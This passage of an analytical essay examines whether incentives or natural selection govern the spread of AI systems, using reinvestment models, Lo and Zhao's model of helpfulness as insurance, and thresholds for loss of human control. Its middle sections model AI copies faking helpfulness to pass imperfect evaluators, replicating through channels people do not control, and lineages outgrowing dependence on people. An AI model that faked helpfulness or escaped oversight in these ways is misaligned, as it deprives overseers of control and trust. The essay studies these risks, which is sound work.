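Alchian illustrated the gap in his 1950 article. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be, because travellers on the other roads run out of fuel. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no traveller has changed course. An observer who saw only the traffic might conclude that drivers had responded to an incentive.

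AI systems need not choose at random for something similar to happen. Suppose two lineages each earn 10% a month on what they own. One reinvests everything in further copies and equipment. The other reinvests half and spends the rest on whatever else it values, such as proving theorems. The lineages therefore grow by 10% and 5% a month. If the full reinvestor starts with 1% of the total, its share $p$ after $t$ months follows

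$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\left(\frac{1.10}{1.05}\right)^t$$

and reaches a half when $t = \ln 99/\ln(1.10/1.05)$, or about 99 months.

| Month | Full reinvestor's share of the total | Average share of earnings reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 50 | 9% | 55% |
| 99 | 50% | 75% |
| 150 | 92% | 96% |

Every system pursued its own aims throughout. No system deceived anyone, no aims changed, and the return stayed at 10%. The theorem-proving lineage grew to about 125 times its original size over 99 months. But most of the wealth initially belonged to systems that spend half their earnings, and by the end most of it belonged to systems that spend nothing. In the Price equation, the covariance between reinvestment and growth accounts for this entire change, and the term for changes within lineages is zero.

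A defender of incentive accounts could point out that this result fits ordinary economics. Savers get richer than spenders, and Korinek had already named greater patience as a way for machines to accumulate resources. But explaining the result takes two steps. The lineages' aims explain how much each one reinvests, and a separate growth equation explains why lineages with one kind of aim come to control most of the wealth. The second step is selection in the minimal sense, even if economists call it something else.

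#### When resources run out

Growth of 10% a month can't last, and limits on growth make the effect harsher. Suppose the total number of servers is fixed, and 5% of them wear out each month. The return on a server falls until reinvestment only just replaces the losses. A lineage that reinvests half its return needs a return of 10% to hold its position, while a full reinvestor needs 5%. As the full reinvestor's share grows, the return drops from nearly 10% towards 5%, at which point the other lineage is shrinking by 2.5% a month, even though it is still choosing exactly as it prefers. Korinek has the same mechanism in mind when he says that the danger to humanity lies in resources that nobody can reproduce.

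#### The economics of evolving preferences

Economists who study how preferences evolve put both steps into one model. Players choose according to their preferences, and the material results of those choices determine which preferences become more common. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises this work as showing that concern for others can survive if other players can observe and return it, or if players with similar preferences meet often enough.

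An AI system that resents unfairness can do better in bargaining, but only if the other side knows about the resentment. Suppose two systems must agree on how to split 100 dollars, and one makes an offer. If the system receiving the offer cares only about money, it accepts anything, so the other offers it 10. If it resents unfairness, it refuses anything under 40. When the other system knows this, it offers 40. Otherwise it offers 10, the resentful system refuses, and neither gets anything.

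A system can end up with more resources because it wants something other than resources, so selection among aims doesn't always favour plain selfishness. Predicting which aims will spread requires specifying what the players can learn about one another. AI systems could in principle let others inspect their code, though inspecting a model's weights currently reveals little about its aims.

### When selection among aims is weak

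The reinvestment example assumes that the lineages' aims differ enough to affect their growth, which may not hold for real AI systems. If the second lineage reinvested 98% of its earnings instead of half, the lineage that reinvests everything would need about 2,500 months, or 210 years, to reach half of the total. And if all the systems care about the same result, as copies of one model might, then which copy grows fastest hardly affects that result.

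Lineages can also guard their aims against change. If every lineage reinvests half and no successor ever departs from this, selection has no differences to act on. But the guarding has to be nearly perfect. In a population of a million equally wealthy systems, if a single successor began to reinvest everything, its descendants would hold half the wealth in about 297 months, or just under 25 years. Guarding does not remove differences that already exist, and it can make their effects more reliable, as Harris's locked copies show.

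Competition matters too, because two lineages that don't need the same customers, servers or energy can grow at different rates without harming each other. A slower-growing lineage can also survive if defending what it has takes much less effort than seizing it. In these cases its share of the total falls, but it can go on pursuing its aims indefinitely.

A far-sighted lineage can also match its rival's growth. Suppose the theorem-proving lineage notices the trend at month 50 and starts to reinvest everything, intending to prove its theorems later. The rival's share then stays at about 9%. This is an important objection to the idea that competition must eliminate every aim except growth, because a system with almost any long-term aim has a reason to grow first. Incentives fully explain the switch. But matching works only for aims that can wait, and while the race continues, the two lineages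 behave identically and neither proves any theorems.

Finally, somebody might enforce limits on growth. A tax that halved everyone's reinvested earnings would reduce the two growth rates to 5% and 2.5% a month, which would only delay the result from 99 months to about 191. A cap of 5% a month on all lineages would keep the shares at 1% and 99% permanently. In Bostrom's terms, the cap changes the fitness function, because reinvesting more than half no longer brings extra growth. The cap would need an enforcer able to stop the lineage that would gain the most from breaking it.

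### Three claims about the failure of incentives

People who say that incentives no longer explain the spread of AI could mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs.

Even if human incentives fail to explain why AI systems propagate, the explanation need not be evolutionary. If a self-funding agent buys copies of itself because they serve its aims, its own incentives explain the purchase, and an economist only has to include the agent as another decision-maker. The same is true of an AI system that picks a successor according to its own preferences. In such cases, Boudry's claim that the harm derives from human intentions would be wrong, but his doubts about blind evolution could still be right.

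The claim that all incentives fail is much harder to establish for capable AI systems. It is true of the 32-byte programs in Cicala and colleagues' digital soup, which spread without choosing anything, and partly true of an A-corp that collapses because its manager misjudged a colleague. But a system that can plan will usually respond to incentives, and Boudry and Friederich have good reason to expect escaped AI systems to plan.

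Incentives explain what decision-makers choose, but selection also affects which decision-makers remain. This is true even if they have foresight, make no mistakes and don't mutate. It applies to human firms as well as AI lineages, and it is the version of the evolutionary argument that holds up best when AI systems are among the decision-makers. It is also less alarming than Hendrycks's conclusion, because the aims that spread depend on what brings growth in a given environment, and a reputation for fairness sometimes brings growth.

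The difference affects what a regulator should measure. A subsidy for proving theorems might persuade the full reinvestor to prove some, and the incentive would then have worked. But if the reinvestor still grew by 10% a month and its rival by 5%, it would reach half of the total in the same 99 months.

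## A model of what happens as AI needs human help less

A reputation for fairness benefits a player only if other players reward it. Similarly, helping people makes an AI lineage grow only if people do something for the lineage in return. In November 2026 Lo and Zhao published a mathematical model of this exchange, in the same paper that reviews research on evolving preferences. They begin with Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people. They conclude that this dependence would lead to kind treatment only if people direct their help towards the AI systems that benefit them and those systems continue to need it.

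### Shocks, costs and repairs

The unit of time in the model is an AI generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts about three months to a year. The copies in a lineage inherit the same policy, which sets the probability $f$ that a copy performs a service for people instead of putting all its resources into replicating itself. Lo and Zhao give public-health work and infrastructure maintenance as examples of such services.

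In a normal generation, a self-serving copy leaves $m$ copies. A helpful one spends a share $c$ of its resources on the service, so it leaves $m(1-c)$. But with probability $p$ a generation brings a shock that hits every copy at once, such as a fault in the weights they share, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, a copy has successors only if something restores it. The lineage's own capacity for autonomous restoration provides $h_A$ successors per copy, and people can add another $h_H$. They give this help to a helpful copy with probability $s$, the targeting accuracy, and to a self-serving copy with probability $1-s$. On average, each copy leaves this many successors:

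| | Normal generation | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | $m(1-c)$ | $sh_H + h_A$ |
| Self-serving copy | $m$ | $(1-s)h_H + h_A$ |

If $s$ is a half, people help both kinds equally often, and selection never favours the service, even if it makes people richer and better at repairing computers. A lineage that cures a disease may increase the number of engineers, but its rivals get just as much help from them without doing the work of finding the cure.

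### Why compounded growth decides the outcome

The lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest expected logarithm of growth, which need not be the one whose copies leave the most successors on average. Growth compounds. If a lineage multiplies by a factor $g_t$ in generation $t$, its size after $T$ generations is its starting size times the product of all the factors, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

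$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{N_T}{N_0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log g_t \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{E}[\log g]$$

Over many generations, the average on the right approaches its expected value. A lineage with a higher expected logarithm than its rival therefore eventually outnumbers it by an arbitrarily large ratio. But a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero, no matter how large the earlier factors were.

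The model extends *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), which uses the example of animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Three quarters of generations are sunny, and in those each valley nest produces three offspring and each plateau nest produces none. In rainy generations the numbers are reversed. Because most generations are sunny, any single animal does best in the valley. In a simulation, a type that always nested there grew from 10 animals to almost 16 million in 13 generations, then died out in the fourteenth, when it rained. A type that chose the valley three times out of four had only about 31,000 members by generation 13, but 174 million by generation 25.

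If the weather varied independently from nest to nest, the type that always chose the valley would outcompete the others. A quarter of its nests would fail in each generation, but never all of them at once. Mixing is an advantage only because the animals all face the same weather.

### Helping people as insurance

AI copies that share weights and infrastructure also share risks. Suppose that $p = 0.02$ and $c = 0.05$, so that a shock comes once in 50 generations on average and the service uses 5% of a copy's resources. To keep the first calculation simple, let $m$ and $h_H$ both be 1, with perfect targeting and no autonomous restoration. A helpful copy leaves 0.05 fewer successors than a self-serving one in 98% of generations, and one more in the other 2%. On average, it loses 0.049 successors per generation and gains 0.02, so helping appears to put it at a disadvantage.

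The outcome is different over 50 generations that include one shock. A wholly self-serving lineage ends with nothing, while a wholly helpful one ends at $0.95^{49}$, or 8% of its original size. A lineage in which 40% of copies help ends at $0.98^{49} \times 0.4$, or 15%, and one in which 10% help ends at 8%. A larger $m$ would raise all these figures in the same proportion. Helpful copies make the lineage slightly smaller in every normal generation, but after a shock they are the part that people rebuild.

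The best share balances the two effects. With $r = 2s - 1$, which runs from 0 when people help indiscriminately to 1 when they never make a mistake, it satisfies

$$\frac{p\,r\,h_H}{(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H} = \frac{(1-p)\,c}{1-fc}$$

The left side is what a slightly more helpful lineage gains from shocks, in units of expected log growth, and the right side is what it loses in normal generations. Solving for $f$ gives the helpful share that selection favours:

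$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} \;-\; (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} \;-\; (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

Negative results are set to 0 and results above 1 are set to 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the price of the service. The second term subtracts for human help that reaches copies that never paid for it, and the third subtracts for the lineage's ability to recover by itself. Only the ratio $h_A/h_H$ matters here, so a lineage that can recover only modestly by itself may still have little use for people if they can't do much either.

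With the same $p$ and $c$, the helpful share is:

| Ratio of autonomous to human restoration | Perfect targeting | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 28% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 3% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the best case, fewer than half of the copies help. If the lineage has no autonomous restoration, accuracy must exceed about 0.78 for selection to favour any helping. If targeting is perfect, the incentive to help disappears once the ratio reaches about 0.41, when people still supply roughly 70% of the restoration that a helpful copy receives. A lineage can therefore stop benefiting from helping long before it could manage without people, which counts against Butler's suggestion.

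### Payment in normal times

All this assumes that people help only after failures. Lo and Zhao also let them reward copies in normal generations, for example with data, hardware or money, using the same targeting accuracy. If the reward is a fraction $B$ of a copy's normal yield, selection favours a wholly helpful lineage whenever

$$rB \geq c$$

With an accuracy of 0.9 and a service that uses 5% of yield, a reward of 6.25% is enough to keep copies helpful. This threshold doesn't depend on autonomous restoration, so a lineage that can rebuild itself after any disaster will still consist of helpful copies if helping brings a net gain every day. Even a smaller reward has an effect. With perfect targeting and a ratio of 0.41, a reward of 2% of yield raises the helpful share from zero to about 27%.

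The threshold at 0.41 applies only to services that nobody pays for at the time. Ordinary customers do pay at the time for much of what they want from AI systems, but they still have to tell good work from bad, because $r$ multiplies the reward.

### Three ways to lose the incentive

The ratio and the targeting accuracy can both change as the populations evolve. For example, lineages might invest in their own means of recovery. Suppose each unit of yield spent on autonomous restoration produces $\zeta$ units of restoration. A unit spent on helping people brings in $rh_H/c$ units of human restoration, which is 20 with perfect targeting, $h_H = 1$ and $c = 0.05$. Selection favours whichever produces more restoration per unit of yield. If better technology raises $\zeta$ from 19 to 21, the helpful share drops from 40% to zero.

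The lineage spends 2% of its yield on insurance both before and after the change. Before, 40% of its copies spend 5% each on people, and afterwards the 2% goes to backup equipment. Helpfulness declines gradually as the ratio rises if autonomous restoration uses no yield, but if lineages have to spend yield on it, the decline is sudden and someone watching only the AI systems' behavior would get no warning.

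AI lineages can also become less dependent on people without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's expected help shrinks as the AI population grows. Suppose the ratio starts at 0.05, with perfect targeting and a helpful share of 35%. When the population has quadrupled, the ratio is 0.2 and the share is about 20%. When the population has grown a little more than eightfold, the share is zero. The loss is permanent if the population can keep growing without human restoration. If it can't, shocks repeatedly shrink it, and helping is advantageous again for a while.

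This dilution matters more when help is limited, as with engineers' hours or spare hardware, than when it comes as a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as a thousand. Lo and Zhao assume limited help when they analyze dilution, but when they study how the two populations grow together, they assume help that, like a patch, can serve more copies without running out.

The third danger is that people stop checking which AI systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and Lo and Zhao suppose that some people check while others help indiscriminately. In the running example, at least 55% of people must check to bring average accuracy above 0.78, even if those who check never make mistakes. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who check make an effort that others avoid, and in the model they die out over many human generations. If they keep some of the benefit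 for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

Incentives explain this last result at least as well as evolution does. People leave work to others when they can enjoy the results without doing it, and they don't need to inherit the habit. The incentive explanation also suggests an ordinary remedy, which is for a government to use taxes to pay for the checking. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change this part of their analysis.

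### When some help is too little

The helpful share that suits an AI lineage may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises the growth rate of the human population and self-serving activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Let $\beta_+$ be the benefit from a unit of helpful activity and $\beta_-$ the harm from a unit of the other kind. If the influence of AI can grow without limit, people need a helpful share of at least

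$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

Suppose helpful activity does twice as much good as self-serving activity does harm, so the required share of helpful activity is a third. In the running example with perfect targeting, the ratio of autonomous to human restoration must then stay below about 0.07, compared with the 0.41 at which helping disappears. With no autonomous restoration, targeting accuracy must exceed 0.94 instead of 0.78. If selection favours some helping but less than a third, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model eventually declines towards zero.

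An AI lineage that can't restore its own copies can't keep reducing the human population. As people become fewer, they restore fewer copies, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply and people recover. The lineage's dependence on people therefore gives them some protection, even when it produces little kindness toward them.

When a lineage can restore itself, luck may decide the outcome. In one set of simulations by Lo and Zhao, growing human numbers raised people's capacity to restore AI, which made helping more worthwhile, while growing AI numbers made any shortfall in helping more harmful. The helpful share reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 sequences of shocks, all run from the same starting point. Lo and Zhao describe two runs in detail. The run that went well for people had five shocks in the first human generation, compared with one in the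 run that went badly. The additional shocks slowed the growth of AI while people caught up.

These population results are the most speculative part of the paper. Lo and Zhao assume the effect of AI on human population growth rather than deriving it from an account of production or income.

### Control by imperfect evaluation

People now have a stronger means of influence than giving or withholding repairs, because they can refuse to deploy an AI system or to pay for its computing. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty, the share of its successors that a copy loses when evaluators judge it self-serving. They leave shocks out of this part and compare four types. One serves itself and takes the penalty, one really helps, one uses resources to look helpful, and one uses resources to replicate through channels people don't control.

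In their example, helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, faking help takes 15% and escaping takes 20%, and evaluators misjudge one copy in ten. The helpful type grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, copies do better by being self-serving and accepting the penalty. Above it, wrongful penalties reduce the growth of helpful copies so much that faking does better. At a penalty of 90%, a helpful copy keeps 82% of its successors on average, after both the resources spent on helping and the wrongful penalties, while a copy that fakes helpfulness keeps 85%.

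This gives exact conditions under which Müller and colleagues' worry about judging AI by outward behaviour holds. It also assumes that the fakers' disguise always works, which favours them. If evaluators caught even some fakers, severe penalties would hurt them too, and the upper limit would rise.

Penalties also require people who can manage without AI. Staying independent puts people at a disadvantage and helps them mainly when AI systems fail. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao find that selection among people favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of such a failure over a human generation, divided by the size of the disadvantage. If the disadvantage is 30%, the chance of failure is 0.2% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in each human generation, the share is about 32%. More reliable AI would lower it.

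Once people stop controlling replication, the helpful AIs that this control produced will survive only if helping people still gives them a net advantage. If people then help all AIs indiscriminately, and helping people reduces an AI's replication by 5% per generation, a wholly helpful lineage will typically shrink by 92% relative to a self-serving one over 50 generations.

### What ends at the threshold

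In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection matters even while people are in control, although the debate between Hendrycks and Boudry can make it seem to start mattering only when they lose it. The same growth equation applies whether a lineage depends on people for every repair or never needs them, and in both cases the policy with the fastest compounded growth prevails. But the advantage of benefiting people disappears at a ratio of 0.41.

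The incentive restatement fits this model better than one might expect. While the ratio is low, one can say that helpful AI systems spread because people restore the systems that help them. This explanation passes the test of whether changing human payoffs would change which variants spread, because anything that leads people to target restoration more accurately raises the helpful share. For instance, when the lineage has no autonomous restoration, raising accuracy from 0.9 to 1 raises the helpful share from 28% to 40%. Beyond the threshold, people may still decide much of the copying, but targeting repairs more accurately no longer makes a difference. To favor helpful systems, they would have to reward help in normal times, increase their own capacity to restore AI, or reduce what AI systems give up by helping.

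The model produces both sides' predictions as special cases. Boudry and Friederich's domesticated AI corresponds to rewards that at least make up for what a system loses by helping, which lead to full helpfulness. Hendrycks's selfish systems prevail when people can't tell them from helpful ones, or when lineages can restore themselves and nobody rewards help in between. Boudry's question about who controls reproduction still matters, but mostly because control is one way to make helpfulness advantageous, and in this model people who control every copy but choose badly do no better than people who control none.

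### How far to trust the assumptions

Selection can act on helpfulness only if successors inherit it. The best large-scale evidence on inheritance among AI models comes from Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), who traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Models in the same family resemble one another, but two models adapted from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This is because developers tend to make the same kinds of change, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English. The study compared descriptions of the models, including their licences, languages and tasks, rather than their behaviour. Even so, it suggests that developers' preferences can override what a model inherits.

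Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. If helpfulness depends on circumstances as much as cheating did, a lineage has no fixed $f$ for selection to act on. Harris's self-designing systems raise a related problem, because a helpful system might design an unhelpful one.

Inheritance matters even more because selection in the model is slow. Selection removes a wholly self-serving lineage at the first shock if nothing can restore that lineage, but it barely distinguishes between moderate policies. In the running example with perfect targeting and no autonomous restoration, a lineage with the ideal helpful share of 40% takes about 900 generations to double its size relative to one with a share of 30%. At two generations a year, that is 450 years. Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after human control ends took between 600 and 2,200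 generations to come close to the favoured share. So for the first few decades, what developers put into AI systems would probably matter more than selection.

AI systems that learn or redesign themselves could adapt faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three cases: fixed inherited behaviour, learning that passes to successors, and systems that generate and test variants of themselves. When learning works well enough, each adapts faster than the one before. But a system that tests its variants against the wrong standard reaches the wrong behaviour sooner, and selection may take a long time to correct it.

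The model also simplifies by making the AI system choose between a helpful action and a self-serving one. This assumes that helping people leaves the system worse off, but much useful work brings in the money that pays for running it. For a translation agent with paying customers, the two actions are largely the same. The model is most relevant to conduct that benefits people without bringing in money, such as honesty that a customer can't verify or caution that protects someone else.

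The insurance argument also requires copies of one lineage to act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies with identical weights may well act alike. If they all take the same action in each generation, a mixture no longer protects the lineage, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none. With the running values and perfect targeting, the ratio at which helping ends then falls from about 0.41 to about 0.09. But below 0.09 every copy helps, which is better for people than 40% of them helping.

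The failures, by contrast, have to be shared, because a lineage gains less from insuring itself when its copies are less likely to fail together. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the environment rewards one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If all copies share the same outcome in every generation, a lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies take the first action and the rest insure it by taking the second. The best proportion for the first action rises to 88% if copies share an outcome in only half of the generations, and to 100% if they never do.

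This requirement conflicts somewhat with accurate targeting. A fault in shared weights affects every copy, but the repair also reaches every copy, including those that never helped anyone. People could still favour one lineage over another by repairing the more helpful one first. They would then be judging whole lineages, whereas the model's formula assumes they judge individual copies.

Finally, nobody has measured the parameters. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they describe as illustrative, assuming no autonomous restoration and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9% of the combinations and enough helping to sustain people in 2.4%. When they made four of the ranges more favourable, the share with enough helping to sustain people rose to 99.7%. With the original ranges and rewards of 20% of normal yield, it was 36%. These percentages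 depend on the chosen ranges, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading them as probabilities.

The chance of a shock, $p$, is especially uncertain. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that eliminate every copy except those someone restores. The value also depends on how long a generation lasts. If developers halved the training cycle while the service still used 5% of each cycle's resources, the chance of a shock per cycle would fall to about 1%, and the largest helpful share that repairs alone could sustain would drop from 40% to 20%. If shocks were ten times rarer than in the running example, that share would be 4%.

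## Where the threshold could be drawn

In the running example from Lo and Zhao, unpaid help for people stops benefiting an AI lineage once the lineage can supply about 41% as much restoration as people can. The threshold could be drawn there, as the point where human incentives no longer govern what spreads. Other writers base the threshold on an AI system's income, the number of its copies, the way it evolves, or whether companies and governments still need people. These can't all be the same event, because an AI system could cross one threshold years before another, or never cross some of them.

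### Copying, money and control

The ability to copy itself is the easiest of these properties to test, since a developer can try it in a laboratory before release. Switching off one machine may not be enough to stop a system that has this ability. But software could copy itself decades ago. In November 1988 the Morris worm, written by a graduate student, spread to thousands of computers on the early internet without anyone ordering a copy. The student had programmed all its traits and it did not evolve, so programmers who understood one copy could stop the rest. A test of copying ability doesn't show whether the copies will survive or differ.

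An agent breaks even when its average revenue covers its costs. It could then keep running without a sponsor, but someone else may still keep the money. A vending machine can cover its costs, for example, while its owner empties the cash box and decides whether to buy another. A break-even threshold would also exclude any program that runs on other people's computers and has no bills to pay.

The threshold could be drawn where new copies outpace takedowns, because people are then failing to shrink the population. But a popular commercial assistant also gains copies faster than it loses them, because customers keep ordering more, so a regulator would have to count only the copies that nobody ordered. Whether a system crosses the threshold also depends as much on its environment as on the system itself. The same weights file could be above the threshold while millions of devices share an unpatched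 flaw and below it a month later, so a developer can't determine before release which side it will be on.

Losing a practical veto over copying sounds closer to what most people mean by losing control. A veto is practical if somebody has the authority to stop the copying, finds out in time, has a method that works and can accept the consequences of stopping it. However, people can lose this veto while incentives still explain the copying. If 10,000 groups hold a model's weights, each can delete only its own copy, yet what each group wants still explains what it copies. Conversely, a manager who approves whichever successor an AI system ranks first has a complete veto, but the manager's incentives may explain very little about which successor that is.

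### Enough variation for cumulative change

A few sentences of text can supply all the heritable variation that selection needs. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that all used the same large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. They solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

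One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with a new one that used a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no information about prices or bankruptcy and no memory of earlier rounds.

At the start, typical agents in the two markets lost units at about the same rate. With 37% of answers correct, fines in one market averaged $0.63 \times 500 = 315$ units, so a typical agent lost 215 units a round. In the other market, a typical agent wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round. Either agent would go bankrupt in its fifth round.

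By the last round, accuracy in the market with fines had risen to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, average length had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10%. The surviving prompts in that market contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which the program removed agents at random. Accuracy in those populations went from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance, so rewriting the prompts doesn't by itself explain the fall in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens.

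This was cumulative selection, and people had complete control of it. Replacing one price list with the other reversed the result, so the case clearly passes the payoff test. The variation threshold therefore identifies populations that can evolve, but not who sets the direction of their evolution.

The threshold could also be drawn at the point where a lineage of AI systems no longer gains on its rivals by benefiting people. The other thresholds don't detect this change, because they don't concern what AI systems do for people. But nobody has measured the quantities that determine this point, and in Lo and Zhao's model a lineage could cross it and behave much as before for centuries.

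### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, placed the threshold where machines do the copying, varying and selecting. On her account, genes were the first replicator and built animals that helped them spread. Humans became good at imitation, which created a second replicator, the meme. People then built computers, which could handle a third kind of information without human help. She called it the teme, for "technological meme", and later the treme.

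Blackmore argued in 2010 that people still did most of the varying and selecting, but that this was changing. Her best example was the search engine, which selects pages by its own rules and presents them in new combinations. She considered self-awareness irrelevant. When a reader described digging through the internet and connecting ideas, she replied that the reader was still the one choosing. She said the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar digging "for their own purposes".

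A 2009 post from the New England Skeptical Society (The NESS) objected that the cycle of information isn't complete without humans. The objection was strong then, since most search results mattered only because somebody read them. It is weaker now that AI agents search, write and act on what other agents have written.

Blackmore's threshold has two versions, and they give different results. The first requires machines to carry out all three processes. The simulated market meets this condition, because a model rewrote the prompts and a program did the rest. The second, in the Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, requires the three processes to happen independently of humans. The market fails this condition, because the experimenters set the prices. The first version tests only whether selection can happen with nobody present, and doesn't account for whether a person wrote the rules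 beforehand.

The second version is better, but for the incentive question, "independently" should mean only that people no longer influence which variants spread. AI could reach that point while it still needs people for electricity. Blackmore wrote that people were still needed to run the power stations, and she suggested that people might end up like mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and descend from free-living bacteria. But a power station that supplies every AI system alike keeps them all running without affecting which ones spread.

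### Enough complexity to evolve more complexity

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve towards still greater complexity may be a more important milestone than artificial general intelligence, which they call "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". They think evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence.

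In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Of today's self-copying systems, Dogariu and Pouwelse's seedboxes are clearly below such a threshold. The only trait that varies among them is a number between 0.35 and 0.9, so a thousand generations of selection would only produce a different number in that range.

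Accurate copying is part of what a lineage needs to get past this stage. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that errors limit how much inherited information selection can preserve. Suppose that the best version of a program leaves $\sigma$ times as many copies as its faulty versions, and that each of its $L$ inherited parts changes with probability $\mu$ when copied. Selection can keep the best version only if

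$$\sigma(1-\mu)^L > 1, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{\mu}$$

If the best version leaves twice as many copies as the others and each copying changes one part in 1,000, the limit on its length is about 690 parts. Copying ten times more accurately raises the limit to about 6,900. An AI lineage that tested its changes before passing them on could exceed this limit, because it would discard many of the errors.

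The complexity threshold separates lineages that might keep producing new abilities from those that will soon stop, but it is very hard to apply in advance. Tierra produced parasites that nobody had designed, but artificial life researchers generally think its evolution then levelled off, a conclusion they reached by running it. A trend towards complexity is also not enough to show that a lineage has crossed the threshold. AI systems are getting bigger and increasingly work in teams, but Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

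A lineage can also pass the threshold and remain under human control. Dogs are far more complex than the threshold requires, and people still control their breeding. An AI lineage could do serious harm without becoming more complex, as many viruses do.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors locate the danger in the institutions that use AI systems, not in the systems themselves. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these institutions couldn't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This dependence gives people a less visible form of influence, in addition to the direct influence they have through voting and consumer choice.

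AI can replace people in each of these roles a little at a time. A firm saves on wages by automating, and a government that taxes AI-run firms needs less from its citizens. The losses reinforce one another, since people with less economic power have less political influence to protect what they have left. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or copying itself, and the authors think the result could be irreversible.

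Human payoffs can explain every step in this process, because somebody saves money each time, but the set of people whose payoffs matter changes. The payoff test would still give a positive result if only a hundred shareholders' payoffs affected the spread of AI. Kulveit and his co-authors draw attention to everyone else's loss of influence, which none of the thresholds based on copying would detect.

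Oil-producing states offer some support. Political scientists have long argued that governments which live on oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens, because they don't need their taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. Dependence doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people. People are protected when they can withhold their help or direct it towards those who treat them well. Directing help in this way is close to what Lo and Zhao call targeting.

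The threshold also misses harm that needs no institution, such as a self-copying program on home devices.

### Five cases

An AI system can pass the payoff test even when people don't decide on its copying, so the table treats the two separately.

| Case | Who decides on copies? | Would changing human payoffs change which variants spread? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's model family | The company | Yes, for traits it can observe | Fines and lost sales change what it trains and releases, but don't remove flaws that its tests miss |
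| A self-funded agent selling to people | The agent | Partly | Customers affect which agents can afford copies, but so do hidden savings and the share of profit spent on copying |
| A persona kept alive by supporters | Supporters and the company hosting the model | Yes, with a qualification | Many supporters would give up if keeping it cost enough, but the persona helped to create their attachment |
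| A self-copying program without revenue | The program | Only through removal | Bounties and security repairs change survival rates, but there are no buyers to influence |
| AI-run firms trading mainly with one another | The firms' AI managers | Weakly | The firms' own choice of suppliers determines which of them grow, while people mainly affect the size of the whole group |

An explanation restated in terms of incentives fits the laboratory case best. It also fits the persona case if it explains how supporters came to want the persona. In the other three cases, people no longer decide whether copying happens, although their money or defences can still change the outcome.

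Whether AI-run firms are past the threshold depends on what they need from outside the group. Suppose a group of them sells 100 million dollars of services a year, of which 95 million goes to other members. If the remaining 5 million comes from people and pays for electricity and chips that the group can't make, a human boycott would stop the whole group. If the firms own the power stations and chip factories, the same boycott would cost them 5% of their sales. But a general boycott affects honest and dishonest firms alike. To favour the honest ones, people would need to know which firms contributed to what they bought, several suppliers back.

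For the extreme case, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, proposes watching for a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, along with robots, factories and power supplies, that could keep making copies indefinitely if every human died. In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Copying would then not require any payoff to humans. But she expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are, so it might be hard to tell when even this demanding threshold was crossed.

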